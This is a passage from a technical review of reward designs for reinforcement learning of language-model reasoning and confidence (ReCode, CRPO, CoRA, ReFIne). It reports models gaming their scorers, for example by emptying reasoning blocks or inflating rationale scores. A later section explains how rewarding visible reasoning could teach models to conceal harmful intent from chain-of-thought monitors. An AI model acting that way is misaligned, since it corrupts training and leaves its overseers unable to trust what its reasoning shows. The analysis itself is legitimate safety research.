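The scorer that takes the least compute is a rule that checks the text for a pattern. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists the rewards for a run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A correct answer earns 2.0, and a reasoning block that is not empty earns 0.1. The remaining 1.6 is for the required tags, the overall format, and the presence of an answer and a number. A wrong answer in perfect format therefore scores 1.7 out of 3.7. Once every response in a group has the right format, this 1.7 no longer affects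 the advantages.

The check on the reasoning block can matter even though a single word is enough to pass it. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a failed early design that combined the accuracy reward with a bonus for responses shorter than others in their group. The model began to leave its reasoning block empty and guess the answer.

Step-level scoring looks at content. A program splits the rationale into steps, and a judge or a trained reward model marks each one. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) combines such marks with a score for the whole response. The reward at token $t$ is

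$$r_t=w_gG+w_sS_t$$

where $G$ is the score for the whole response, $S_t$ is the local score, and $w_g$ and $w_s$ are their weights. For problems from AIME, an American maths competition, a language model judges whether each step is correct, and the full reward also includes the outcome and the format.

By default, the first wrong step and every step after it score zero. If the third of five steps is wrong, only the first two earn anything, even if the last two follow correctly from the third. This avoids rewarding work built on a mistake, but it also means that a model that corrects the mistake in the fourth step earns no step reward for the correction.

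Scoring each step separately can measure validity in more detail than a single score for the whole rationale. However, step scores do not measure whether the steps together justify the answer, or whether they leave out something the reader needs. For example, a rationale made up of true but irrelevant statements could get full marks for every step.

### Judges with and without the correct answer

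A judge with a rubric, a list of written criteria, can assess validity, support and completeness together, and CoRA uses such a judge for its rationale reward. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) replaces GRPO's usual reward with the output of a trained reward model, so correctness affects the update only through that model's score. The reward model's criteria are clinical accuracy and completeness, clarity and concision, and organization and logical coherence.

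A judge that has the correct answer can recognize when a fluent argument reaches a wrong conclusion and look for the mistake. But it may also score a rationale too high for reaching the correct answer, even by a lucky guess, or too low for missing it because of a single slip. If the judge is given a full reference solution, it may also mark down a valid method that differs from the reference.

In the extreme case, the rationale score duplicates the correctness reward. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to every rationale with a right answer and 0.3 to every rationale with a wrong one. Adding half of this score to the correctness reward turns 1 and 0 into 1.45 and 0.15. GRPO's advantages are then exactly those of correctness-only training, so the developer pays to run the judge on every response without teaching the model anything more about reasoning. One way to test whether correctness leaks into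 the rationale score is to have the judge score the same rationale twice, telling it once that the answer is right and once that the answer is wrong.

Without the correct answer, the judge has to check each step on its own, so it tends to miss mistakes that it would make itself. It may also give too much weight to easily visible features, such as an orderly layout or a confident tone.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard it is to tell good reasoning from bad. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each programming problem and kept those whose code, according to GPT-4o, carried out the stated plan. Two of them then checked the reasoning by hand, which produced 219 pairs, each with one sound and one flawed rationale for the same problem. The table shows how often several scorers preferred the sound rationale, next to their results on RewardBench, an older test of choosing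 the better of two finished programs. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

| Scorer | Better reasoning, % | Better program, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.7 | 98.1 |
| ReCode's reward model (7B) | 62.6 | 88.6 |
| EURUS-RM (7B) | 57.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.7 | 77.6 |

The gap between the columns may be overstated, because RewardBench draws on public problems that the models could have seen in training. With 219 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so the top three scorers are hard to tell apart. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a scorer that is nearly perfect at choosing between programs can be wrong about a third of the time when choosing between rationales.

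A designer can also limit what each judge sees. When *BoT-GRPO* trains a model to write web components, one judge sees only the user's request and an image of the finished page, so its score for the page's appearance does not depend on how tidy the code is.

### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

Fan and colleagues built their reward model to use it in training. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write a rationale for each programming problem, then an improved version and a degraded one. The improvements remove redundancy or clarify how one step leads to the next, and the damage consists of subtle flaws such as a factual error or a gap in the logic. The reward model gives a score $s$ to each rationale, and training minimizes

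$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{better}}-s_{\text{worse}}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the better rationale scores 2 and the worse one 1, $\sigma$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, the loss is 1.31. At the 7-billion-parameter size, this training gave 62.6% on the 219 pairs, compared with 57.7% for a version trained to predict numerical scores directly.

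The reward for the model that writes the code is

$$R=R_{\text{fmt}}+R_{\text{out}}+R_{\text{out}}\,R_{\text{proc}}$$

$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right format, $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ is the reasoning score, between 0 and 1. Because the last term is a product, the reasoning score adds to the reward only when the program passes every test. If the format is right, a working program gets a total reward of 2.8 with a reasoning score of 0.8, and 2.3 with a score of 0.3. A failing program in the right format gets 1, even with a reasoning score of 0.95.

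The gate matters most on problems where every response fails. If the three rewards were added without it, only the reasoning score would separate responses with the same format, so the update would favour whatever text gets a high reasoning score. With the gate, such a group produces no update. The gate is not needed to keep wrong answers from overtaking right ones, because even with a simple sum, a correctly formatted failure could earn at most 2, the least a correctly formatted success could earn.

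Fan and colleagues compared the formulas by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each. Under the simple sum, the reasoning score climbed to almost 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on programming tests stagnated. Under the gate, the score rose gradually and stayed moderate, and performance kept improving. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than the sum but worse than the strict gate.

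This is a clear sign that the model had learned to exploit the scorer's errors, although the evidence comes from one model trained for 500 steps. It fits the reason DeepSeek-R1's developers gave for not using neural scorers on reasoning tasks. The curves don't show which features of the text the scorer overrated.

With the gate, ReCode did better than GRPO with correctness and format rewards alone. Average accuracy on several programming benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO and 58.5% after ReCode, which also used 23.4% fewer tokens than GRPO on one benchmark. On three maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% with GRPO and 51.5% with ReCode, whose reward model was trained only on programming. The maths gain is less certain because the two methods tied on the largest benchmark, and the rise on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 33.3% represents two more correct answers out of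 30.

Part of the improvement may come from groups in which every program works. A correctness-only reward provides no training signal in these groups, while the gated reward still favours responses whose reasoning scores higher. The scorer's mistakes can still mislead training there, because the gate does not stop a model that solves a problem from padding its rationale to raise its score.

The gate also discards some information. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) criticizes standard GRPO for giving every wrong answer the same negative feedback, so that partly correct reasoning gets no credit. A strict gate has the same flaw. While building their test pairs, Fan and colleagues found sound plans whose programs failed because of a missing import, and flawed plans whose programs passed by luck. The gate gives the sound plans no reward and the flawed plans whatever reward the scorer assigns.

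Gated training has a further drawback if the rationale is meant for users. A clear rationale is especially useful when the answer is wrong, because it can help the reader find the mistake, but gated training never rewards a model for writing one in that case.

### Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization

Gu and colleagues avoid a learned scorer during reinforcement learning. Their method, Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), uses GRPO with a reward made of rules for multiple-choice medical questions:

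$$r=10\,r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{CR}}+0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise.

The clinical reasoning reward, $r_{\text{CR}}$, scores the response's structure. The model earns 1 if it writes a diagnostic section and a conclusion, each in its own marked field, and splits the diagnostic section into a quick intuitive assessment and a slower analytical one. It earns another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the diagnostic section.

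The consistency reward is the share of effective tokens in the response. It discourages irrelevant text, such as passages in another language. Gu and colleagues consider such text a particular risk when a reward encourages thoroughness.

The maximum score is 12. Accuracy outweighs structure because a right answer earns at least 10, while a perfectly structured wrong answer earns 2. However, responses earn points for structure even if their answers are wrong, so when all the responses to a question are wrong, CRPO still favours the better-structured ones.

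No part of the reward checks medical facts. CRPO rewards a structure that Gu and colleagues expect to make rationales faithful and comprehensive. A conclusion that refers to an irrelevant finding could receive the same 0.5 as one that refers to the decisive finding.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on about 5,000 questions from MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams. Reinforcement learning then used about 5,000 other MedQA questions, with five responses per question. The model trained with CRPO is called Clinical-R1-3B. It was tested on MedQA and on two sets it had not trained on: MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedXpertQA, which contains expert-level questions.

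In the evaluation, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 acted as judges and counted correct medical claims that fit the case, links from a patient's findings to an inference, and unsupported claims. The models labeled "GRPO" and "CRPO" in the table both went through the DeepSeek-R1 stage first.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, % | Correct claims | Findings cited | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
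| MedQA | Original | 42.0 | 6.38 | 3.92 | 0.69 |
| MedQA | GRPO | 51.1 | 11.09 | 4.72 | 0.81 |
| MedQA | CRPO | 53.1 | 12.95 | 5.76 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA | Original | 46.8 | 4.66 | 1.42 | 0.40 |
| MedMCQA | GRPO | 48.9 | 7.66 | 2.31 | 0.81 |
| MedMCQA | CRPO | 58.1 | 9.15 | 5.47 | 0.66 |
| MedXpertQA | Original | 10.5 | 6.25 | 3.61 | 0.69 |
| MedXpertQA | GRPO | 12.6 | 12.07 | 4.42 | 0.80 |
| MedXpertQA | CRPO | 16.1 | 10.66 | 5.15 | 0.79 |

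CRPO was more accurate than GRPO on all three benchmarks, with the largest gap, 9.2 points, on MedMCQA. Without the DeepSeek-R1 stage, CRPO still beat GRPO by 2.1 to 5.3 points. Gu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so the 2-point gaps could be noise. The comparison also doesn't show which of the added rewards helped.

The rationale results are mixed. CRPO's rationales cite more findings on all three benchmarks, which is close to what the cross-reference reward encourages. However, they contain fewer correct claims than GRPO's on MedXpertQA, and more unsupported claims than the original model's on all three benchmarks.

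The counts are harder to interpret because the rationales differ in length. Gu and colleagues report that GRPO shortens rationales sharply and CRPO less so, and a longer text has room for more claims of every kind. A rate per hundred words would be a fairer measure. The evaluation does use different scorers from the training, so the model could not have learned to raise its scores by exploiting their preferences. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the two judges' scores may not match doctors' assessments and that human evaluation is still needed. They also report that CRPO can be unstable, especially without the DeepSeek-R1 stage.

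In one example, a 77-year-old woman who had radiation for breast cancer has developed a lymphoma, and the question is which risk factor was responsible. The GRPO model's rationale describes the radiation as a big risk factor, but its answer is "previous breast cancer", which the rationale doesn't support. The CRPO model's rationale is that the treatment, not the earlier disease, caused the lymphoma, and its answer is radiation.

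### The objection to rewarding visible reasoning

A reward for the rationale depends on its text, so a model can raise its score by reasoning better or by writing text that the scorer wrongly rates as better reasoning. Training reinforces both. With a correctness reward, the reasoning text affects the score only through the answer, so the reward does not directly favor text that looks good.

Besides wasting training, rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable may make a model harder to monitor. Developers check a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, for signs that it intends to do something harmful. The model may learn to leave out those signs and still behave harmfully.

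OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for training its most advanced models with reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, to keep models from evading monitoring of that reasoning. The recommendation doesn't establish that OpenAI trained any particular model this way.

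This separation is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that Anthropic reported in training Claude Mythos. The error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, also affected two other models, and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone does not show that the reasoning became less honest, but it makes later monitoring results harder to trust.

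Supporters of rationale rewards can reply that a rationale written for users differs from private reasoning. A model could reason privately and then write an explanation, and a grader would read and score only the explanation.

In ReCode and CRPO, the rationale for the reader is also the model's working, so they do not fit this description and the objection applies in full. ReCode's reward model scores the block in which the model thinks before it writes the program, and CRPO's rules apply to the section in which the model works out its diagnosis.

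The reply is stronger when a model produces two separate texts, but the same weights generate both, so training on one could change the other. Some evidence suggests that models have less control over their reasoning than over their final output. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study from March 2026 in which models were told how to write, for example to avoid a certain word. They complied in 38–69% of cases when the instruction applied to the final output. When it applied to the reasoning, most models complied in less than 10% of cases, and training with verifiable rewards lowered the rate further.

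Later work at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), qualifies this. Pachocki and colleagues find that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They treat this control as an imperfect proxy for how easy the reasoning is to monitor, and expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

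These results concern how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, not whether rewarding its explanations changes that reasoning as a side effect. To test for the side effect directly, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with a reward for its explanations and one without, and hide the private reasoning from the graders in both cases. The developer could then add misleading remarks to test questions, like the user's guess about Jupiter, and count how often each copy admits in its private reasoning to following them. A lower count in the copy with rewarded explanations would show that the reward had affected the private reasoning despite the separation.

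Even if training left the private reasoning intact, users would still read an explanation shaped to satisfy a judge. Hiding the private reasoning from graders protects the developer's ability to monitor the model, but it doesn't assure users that a persuasive explanation is sound.

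## Rewarding correctness, confidence and rationale support together

RLCR rewards a model for its answer and its confidence, while ReCode and CRPO reward it for its answer and its rationale. CoRA, by Xiong and colleagues, and ReFIne, from 2025, combine all three in a single reward. In CoRA, the scores interact, so high confidence earns less when the rationale is weak. ReFIne scores each quality separately and adds the results.

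### An early reward for quality and confidence

Rewarding confidence together with quality predates both methods. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, first trained one reward model to judge whether a response's quality matched its stated confidence. Good responses with high confidence counted as matches, as did bad responses with low confidence. Training Llama 2 7B on this reward lowered its ECE but also its accuracy. Tao and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write worse responses with low confidence, since those also earned the reward.

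Their final method, CONQORD, scores quality and confidence separately. If response $i$ has a stated confidence $c_i$ and a quality score $q_i$ from a reward model trained on human preferences, its reward is

$$R_i=q_i+0.4\sum_{j\neq i}(c_i-c_j)(q_i-q_j)$$

where the sum runs over the other samples. Suppose there are two responses, with quality scores of 2 and 1 and confidences of 0.9 and 0.5. Each gains 0.16 from the second term. If the confidences were swapped, each would lose 0.16. Confidences of 0.5 and 0.1 would earn the same bonus as 0.9 and 0.5, so the term rewards the right order of confidences without regard to their level.

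CONQORD training lowered ECE in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 7B's ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.19 while its accuracy stayed at 24%. But the correlation between its confidence and the quality of its responses was only 0.11. On the same questions, Zephyr 7B's accuracy fell by five points, and Llama 2 13B still had an ECE of 0.49.

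CONQORD's quality score covers the whole response, so it does not include a separate score for a weak argument that supports a right answer. CoRA scores the argument separately from the answer.

### How CoRA scores a rationale

CoRA works on multiple-choice questions. The model writes a few numbered reasoning steps and then an option letter. A judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, rates the rationale on eight criteria. It receives the question, the options, the rationale and the chosen letter. It may also receive background knowledge, but never the correct option, the official solution or a reference rationale. The background knowledge can still point to the correct answer indirectly.

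Six criteria are the same for every dataset, and the other two depend on the subject. The table shows how much each criterion contributes to the score when the weights that Xiong and colleagues give are multiplied together.

| Criterion | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Valid format | Score is 0 if there is no readable answer |
| Understanding of the task | 0.15 |
| Grounding in evidence | 0.225 |
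| Coherence of the inferences | 0.15 |
| Link from the reasoning to the chosen answer | 0.1875 |
| Structure | 0.0375 |
| First subject criterion | 0.125 |
| Second subject criterion | 0.125 |

For MathQA, a set of maths word problems, the subject criteria are correct computation and a correct setup of the quantities. For MedQA, a set of medical questions, they are correct medical facts and their application to the patient. OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, has similar criteria for scientific facts and their application. A further penalty applies to severe structural failure or unsupported reasoning. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, is the rationale support $Q$.

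Factual errors can have surprisingly little effect on $Q$ under these weights. A rationale that scores zero for its medical facts and full marks on every other criterion still has a $Q$ of 0.875. It scores lower only if the judge also marks down its use of evidence or applies the penalty.

### From three scores to one reward

The confidence $C$ is the answer probability of the chosen option letter. Correctness $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (it isn't the advantage, which has the same letter in GRPO). CoRA first combines $Q$ and $C$ into an alignment score:

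$$T=0.6\,Q+0.4\,C-0.6\max(C-Q,0)-0.4\max(Q-C,0)$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 replaced by the nearer limit. If $C$ and $Q$ are equal, $T$ has the same value. A gap between them lowers it, and the penalty is larger when confidence is the higher of the two. With $C=0.95$ and $Q=0.5$, $T$ is 0.41. With the two values swapped, it is 0.59.

The reward is then

$$R=A(1+0.2\,T)-0.2\,(1-A)\,C-0.1\max(C-Q,0)$$

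The first term rewards a right answer, with a bonus for alignment. The second penalizes confidence in a wrong answer, and the third penalizes confidence that exceeds rationale support, whether or not the answer is right. Four cases with the same confidence show the relative sizes of the three terms.

| Answer | $C$ | $Q$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.173 |
| Right | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.037 |
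| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.195 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.235 |

In the first row, $T$ is 0.89, so the reward is $1+0.178-0.005$.

A right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. The lowest reward for a right answer is 0.9, when the model is certain and its rationale has no support, and the highest reward for a wrong answer is 0, when the model's confidence is 0. A model therefore can't gain from confidence reward hacking, which is deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence.

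Among wrong answers, however, a persuasive rationale scores 0.04 better than a weak one. When all the responses to a question are wrong, only $C$ and $Q$ distinguish them, so training favours lower confidence but also more persuasive rationales for wrong answers. ReCode's gate avoids this by ignoring the reasoning score when the program fails.

Whenever $C$ is above $Q$ and $T$ is above 0, the formula reduces to $1+0.34Q-0.14C$ for a right answer and $0.1Q-0.3C$ for a wrong one. Raising $Q$ by 0.1 adds 0.034 to the reward of a right answer, while lowering $C$ by 0.1 adds only 0.014. For an overconfident model that is usually right, improving the judge's score therefore increases the reward more than lowering confidence by the same amount.

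### The confidence with the highest expected reward

CoRA's reward is not a proper scoring rule, as a short calculation shows. Hold $Q$ fixed, and let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. As $C$ rises, the expected reward changes at a rate of

$$0.36\,p-0.2\quad\text{for } C<Q,\qquad 0.16\,p-0.3\quad\text{for } C>Q$$

The second rate is always negative, although its value is different where $T$ has reached 0, so the best confidence is never above $Q$. The first rate is positive only when $p$ is greater than 5/9 (about 0.56), so the best confidence is $Q$ when $p$ is above that threshold and 0 when it is below.

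| Chance of being right, $p$ | Rationale support, $Q$ | Best $C$ under CoRA | Best $C$ under a proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |

Above the threshold, the best confidence to report depends on the judge's score, not on $p$. If the judge gives their rationales 0.9, the best confidence is 0.9 for both a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time.

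Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give general conditions that help to locate the problem. They write $f(c)$ for the reward of a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ for that of a wrong one. They ask for three properties. As confidence rises, $f$ should not fall and $g$ should not rise. The true probability should be among the best confidences to report. And a model that reports it should not earn less when its chance of being right goes up. They prove that a smooth reward has all three exactly when

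$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0$$

at every confidence, and $f$ is at least as high as $g$ near zero confidence.

RLCR passes this test because both fractions equal −2 at every confidence level. CoRA fails it when $Q$ is fixed, because below $Q$, $f'$ is 0.16 and $g'$ is −0.2, which makes the two fractions equal only at $c=5/9$. Above $Q$, the reward for a right answer falls as confidence rises, which breaks the first property. CoRA therefore gives the model no incentive to report its true probability of being right. It does have the third property, since a higher chance of being right always raises the expected reward, so the model still has an incentive to answer correctly.

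The reward gained by misstating confidence varies with $p$ and $Q$. At $p=0.6$ and $Q=0.9$, a confidence of 0.9 earns only 0.005 more than the calibrated 0.6. At $p=0.95$ and $Q=0.5$, lowering confidence from 0.95 to 0.5 earns 0.067 more, so the incentive to understate confidence with a poorly rated rationale is stronger here than the incentive to overstate it with a highly rated one.

This calculation is limited because it treats $C$ as a number that the model can choose freely. In CoRA, $C$ is also the probability that the model samples that answer, so the model can't report a confidence of 0 in an answer and keep giving it. When GRPO reinforces a response with a correct answer, it also raises $C$ by making the answer letter more likely. Gao and colleagues showed that rewarding sampled answers for correctness favours certainty in the most likely option, and a reward of this kind is the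 largest part of CoRA's reward.

Suppose a question has two options, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with 40%. The rationale argues for A, so the judge gives it a $Q$ of 0.9 if the model chooses A and 0.1 if it chooses B. If the model samples directly from its option probabilities, its expected reward depends on the probability it assigns to A:

| Probability of A | Expected reward |
|---|---|
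| 0.6 | 0.509 |
| 0.9 | 0.612 |
| 1.0 | 0.616 |

Certainty gives the best result here because the pull towards one answer is stronger than the pull towards $Q$. Neither leads to the calibrated value of 0.6.

A combined reward can keep a separate calibration term alongside a second target for confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to matching each sentence's confidence to a target for faithful expression. The sum also includes a Brier-based term that compares the response's average confidence with whether the response was correct. The two targets can still conflict, but the chance of being right directly influences the best confidence, which it does not do in CoRA once $p$ is above 5/9.

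### Results on three datasets

Xiong and colleagues trained Ministral 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on MathQA, MedQA and OpenBookQA. For each dataset, they trained on 200 questions in a single pass, with eight responses per question, and tested on 500 separate questions. Each run used only 1,600 responses, which is a small amount of training. They used LoRA, which updates only a small set of weights added to each model.

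Xiong and colleagues mainly compared their method with GRPO that rewarded only correctness, under the same setup. They also tested each model before training and after supervised fine-tuning on 200 worked examples.

Their new measure, alignment error, is the average absolute gap between $C$ and $Q$. Three judges scored the test rationales: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, which was also the judge during training. Each table cell gives the GRPO result, then the CoRA result, and the alignment errors come from the Llama judge.

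| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, % | ECE | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | Ministral | 79.8 / 80.2 | 0.079 / 0.066 | 0.046 / 0.017 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5 | 77.2 / 76.4 | 0.139 / 0.111 | 0.103 / 0.095 |
| MathQA | Gemma 2 | 61.8 / 63.4 | 0.299 / 0.256 | 0.157 / 0.113 |
| MedQA | Ministral | 66.8 / 64.6 | 0.304 / 0.319 | 0.058 / 0.051 |
| MedQA | Qwen2.5 | 54.4 / 52.0 | 0.352 / 0.397 | 0.223 / 0.203 |
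| MedQA | Gemma 2 | 54.6 / 55.6 | 0.433 / 0.422 | 0.169 / 0.060 |
| OpenBookQA | Ministral | 86.4 / 87.4 | 0.115 / 0.117 | 0.046 / 0.037 |
| OpenBookQA | Qwen2.5 | 82.6 / 86.0 | 0.107 / 0.119 | 0.095 / 0.057 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma 2 | 84.2 / 84.0 | 0.145 / 0.141 | 0.076 / 0.073 |

The gains are clearest on MathQA. CoRA lowered ECE for all three models, and all three judges gave it higher rationale support and a lower alignment error than GRPO.

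On new medical questions from MedQA, correctness-only GRPO was more accurate and better calibrated than CoRA for Ministral and Qwen2.5. For both models, CoRA had a slightly lower alignment error under the Llama judge, but GRPO had the lower error under the other two judges. One of these was the judge whose scores CoRA was trained on, and under it Qwen2.5's alignment error was 0.286 with GRPO and 0.323 with CoRA. For Gemma 2, however, CoRA had a much lower alignment error than GRPO under every judge.

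On OpenBookQA, CoRA had a lower alignment error than GRPO under all three judges, while ECE barely changed for Ministral and Gemma 2 and rose slightly for Qwen2.5. For Ministral, supervised fine-tuning had a lower alignment error than CoRA under two of the judges.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that results differ between datasets because a judge can assess some rationales more reliably than others. A maths solution has explicit steps to check, whereas a medical argument requires specialist knowledge that both the model and the judge may lack.

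Many of these differences could be due to chance. With 500 questions, the standard error of a difference in accuracy between two methods is about 2 to 3 points if their results are treated as independent. The largest difference, 3.4 points for Qwen2.5 on OpenBookQA, is about 1.5 of these standard errors. The standard error is usually smaller when methods answer the same questions, as they did here. The largest ECE differences are similarly uncertain, because most of the noise in ECE also comes from which answers happen to be right.

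Some of the alignment results are stronger. If the gap between $C$ and $Q$ has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across responses, the standard error of a difference is about 0.013. Gemma 2's reduction of 0.109 on MedQA is about eight times that standard error, while Ministral's reduction of 0.007 is about half of it. None of these estimates includes variation between training runs. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that clearer trends may require more training data and several random seeds.

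### What a lower alignment error means

A model can reduce the alignment error by lowering its confidence or by getting higher scores from the judge. Gemma 2's large improvement on MedQA came almost entirely from higher judge scores. The Llama judge's mean $Q$ rose from 0.826 under GRPO to 0.945 under CoRA. This increase of 0.118 is slightly larger than the fall in alignment error.

The CoRA version's confidence hardly changed. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which comes to about 0.98 for both methods. The CoRA version was still wrong 44% of the time despite this confidence, but the judge rated its rationales much higher.

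Alignment can conflict with calibration. For Ministral on MedQA, the Llama judge gave CoRA's rationales an average score of 0.95, while 64.6% of the answers were right. If confidence equalled $Q$ on every response, the alignment error would be zero, but the mean confidence would be 0.95 and ECE would be at least 0.30. Confidence can meet both goals only if the judge's scores match the chance of being right, but the judge is instructed to rate support for the chosen answer, not whether that answer is correct.

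Xiong and colleagues present alignment as a complement to calibration. A model can be calibrated on average and still give individual responses more confidence than their rationales justify, and a user sees only one response at a time. This is a good reason to measure alignment but a weaker reason to train confidence towards $Q$, because a user who acts on the answer needs to know how likely it is to be right.

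The experiments compare the full reward with a reward for correctness alone, so they don't show how much each added term contributes. Training a version with the rationale bonus but no confidence penalties would help separate their effects.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct from surface features of the reasoning, such as length, hedging words and share of digits. For Qwen2.5 on MathQA, the classifier's AUROC was 0.74 with CoRA and 0.59 with GRPO. On the other two datasets, it was between 0.50 and 0.63 for all three CoRA models. So even after CoRA training, the wording of a medical or science rationale does little to help a reader spot a wrong answer.

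The Brier scores seem to use the older multi-option form, so they are useful only for comparing methods within the paper. CoRA has a lower Brier score than GRPO in seven of nine combinations. The abstract reports that alignment error falls by up to 26.51%, but this figure has no obvious match in the detailed results. For Gemma 2 on MedQA, for instance, the error falls by 64% relative to GRPO.

The results for Ministral on MathQA are also inconsistent with each other. An accuracy of 80.2% and an ECE of 0.066 imply a mean confidence of at most 0.868, but a mean $Q$ of 0.982 and an alignment error of 0.017 imply at least 0.965. One possible explanation is that the first pair of figures includes responses without a readable answer and the second pair does not.

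### ReFIne and the additive alternative

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to divide a response into six marked sections: an interpretation of the problem, a list of facts, a plan, the reasoning, the final answer and a self-assessment. The self-assessment ends with a confidence rating from 0 to 10.

Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters first learned this format by imitating about 8,000 correct maths solutions. Because nearly all solutions with right answers came with high confidence, Sun and colleagues spread the confidence scores over more of the scale while keeping their order. They then applied GRPO to 2,000 problems, including 1,400 that Qwen3-8B had previously got wrong, with four responses per problem. The reward is

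$$R=0.25\,r_{\text{corr}}+0.25\,r_{\text{struct}}+0.25\,r_{\text{ref}}+0.25\big(1-(c-r_{\text{corr}})^2\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{corr}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The structure reward $r_{\text{struct}}$ is 1 if every section marker appears once and in order. The term $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the share of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that a text search finds in the reasoning section. Confidence $c$ is the stated score divided by ten. A missing score lowers the reward by a further 0.25.

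The correctness and confidence terms add up to a rescaled and shifted version of RLCR's reward. Because the scores are added and the other two terms do not depend on confidence, the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right, to the nearest tenth. CoRA loses this property by making confidence interact with rationale support.

One drawback of the equal weights is that correctness no longer dominates the reward. A right answer with confidence 0.9 and a complete structure but no references earns 0.7475, the same as a wrong answer with confidence 0.1, a complete structure and all three references. The structure term separates responses only while some still have the wrong format, and the fully trained ReFIne models got the format right in over 99.7% of responses on average. The use of references varies more. Before GRPO, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning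 on AIME 2024 referred to the facts section in 16% of responses, compared with 86% afterwards.

A model could earn the reference reward by inserting the three words anywhere. Claude Opus judged that 92–98% of the references fitted the surrounding reasoning, which suggests that this rarely happened. But the reward only measures whether a rationale mentions its stated facts, not whether those facts support the answer.

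### What ReFIne changed

Sun and colleagues compared ReFIne with Plain, a version trained on the same amount of data with ordinary reasoning and a correctness-only reward. Plain was not trained to give a confidence estimate and often omitted it when prompted, so its scores cover only the responses that included one. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The first three test sets are graduate-level science questions, maths problems and grade-school maths, and the others cover common sense, code and school science.

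| Test set | Plain responses with a confidence, % | ECE, Plain | ECE, ReFIne | AUROC, Plain | AUROC, ReFIne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 28.7 | 0.318 | 0.196 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| MATH-500 | 60.1 | 0.105 | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 0.708 | 0.043 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| CommonsenseQA | 93.9 | 0.068 | 0.139 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| CodeMMLU | 43.8 | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.1 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

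ReFIne stated a confidence in at least 99.8% of responses on every set. Its calibration was better than Plain's on the first three sets but worse on the last three, which are further from its training problems. The GSM8K gap is also less impressive than it looks. At an accuracy of about 95%, Plain could have an ECE of 0.71 only if its stated confidence averaged around 0.24, so it was either severely underconfident or used the scale differently.

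ReFIne's accuracy was similar to Plain's on MATH-500 and GSM8K but lower on harder competition problems. On AIME 2025, the 8-billion-parameter ReFIne model scored 56.7%, compared with 68.3% for Plain. Across three such competitions, ReFIne scored 1 to 12 points lower than Plain at all three model sizes.

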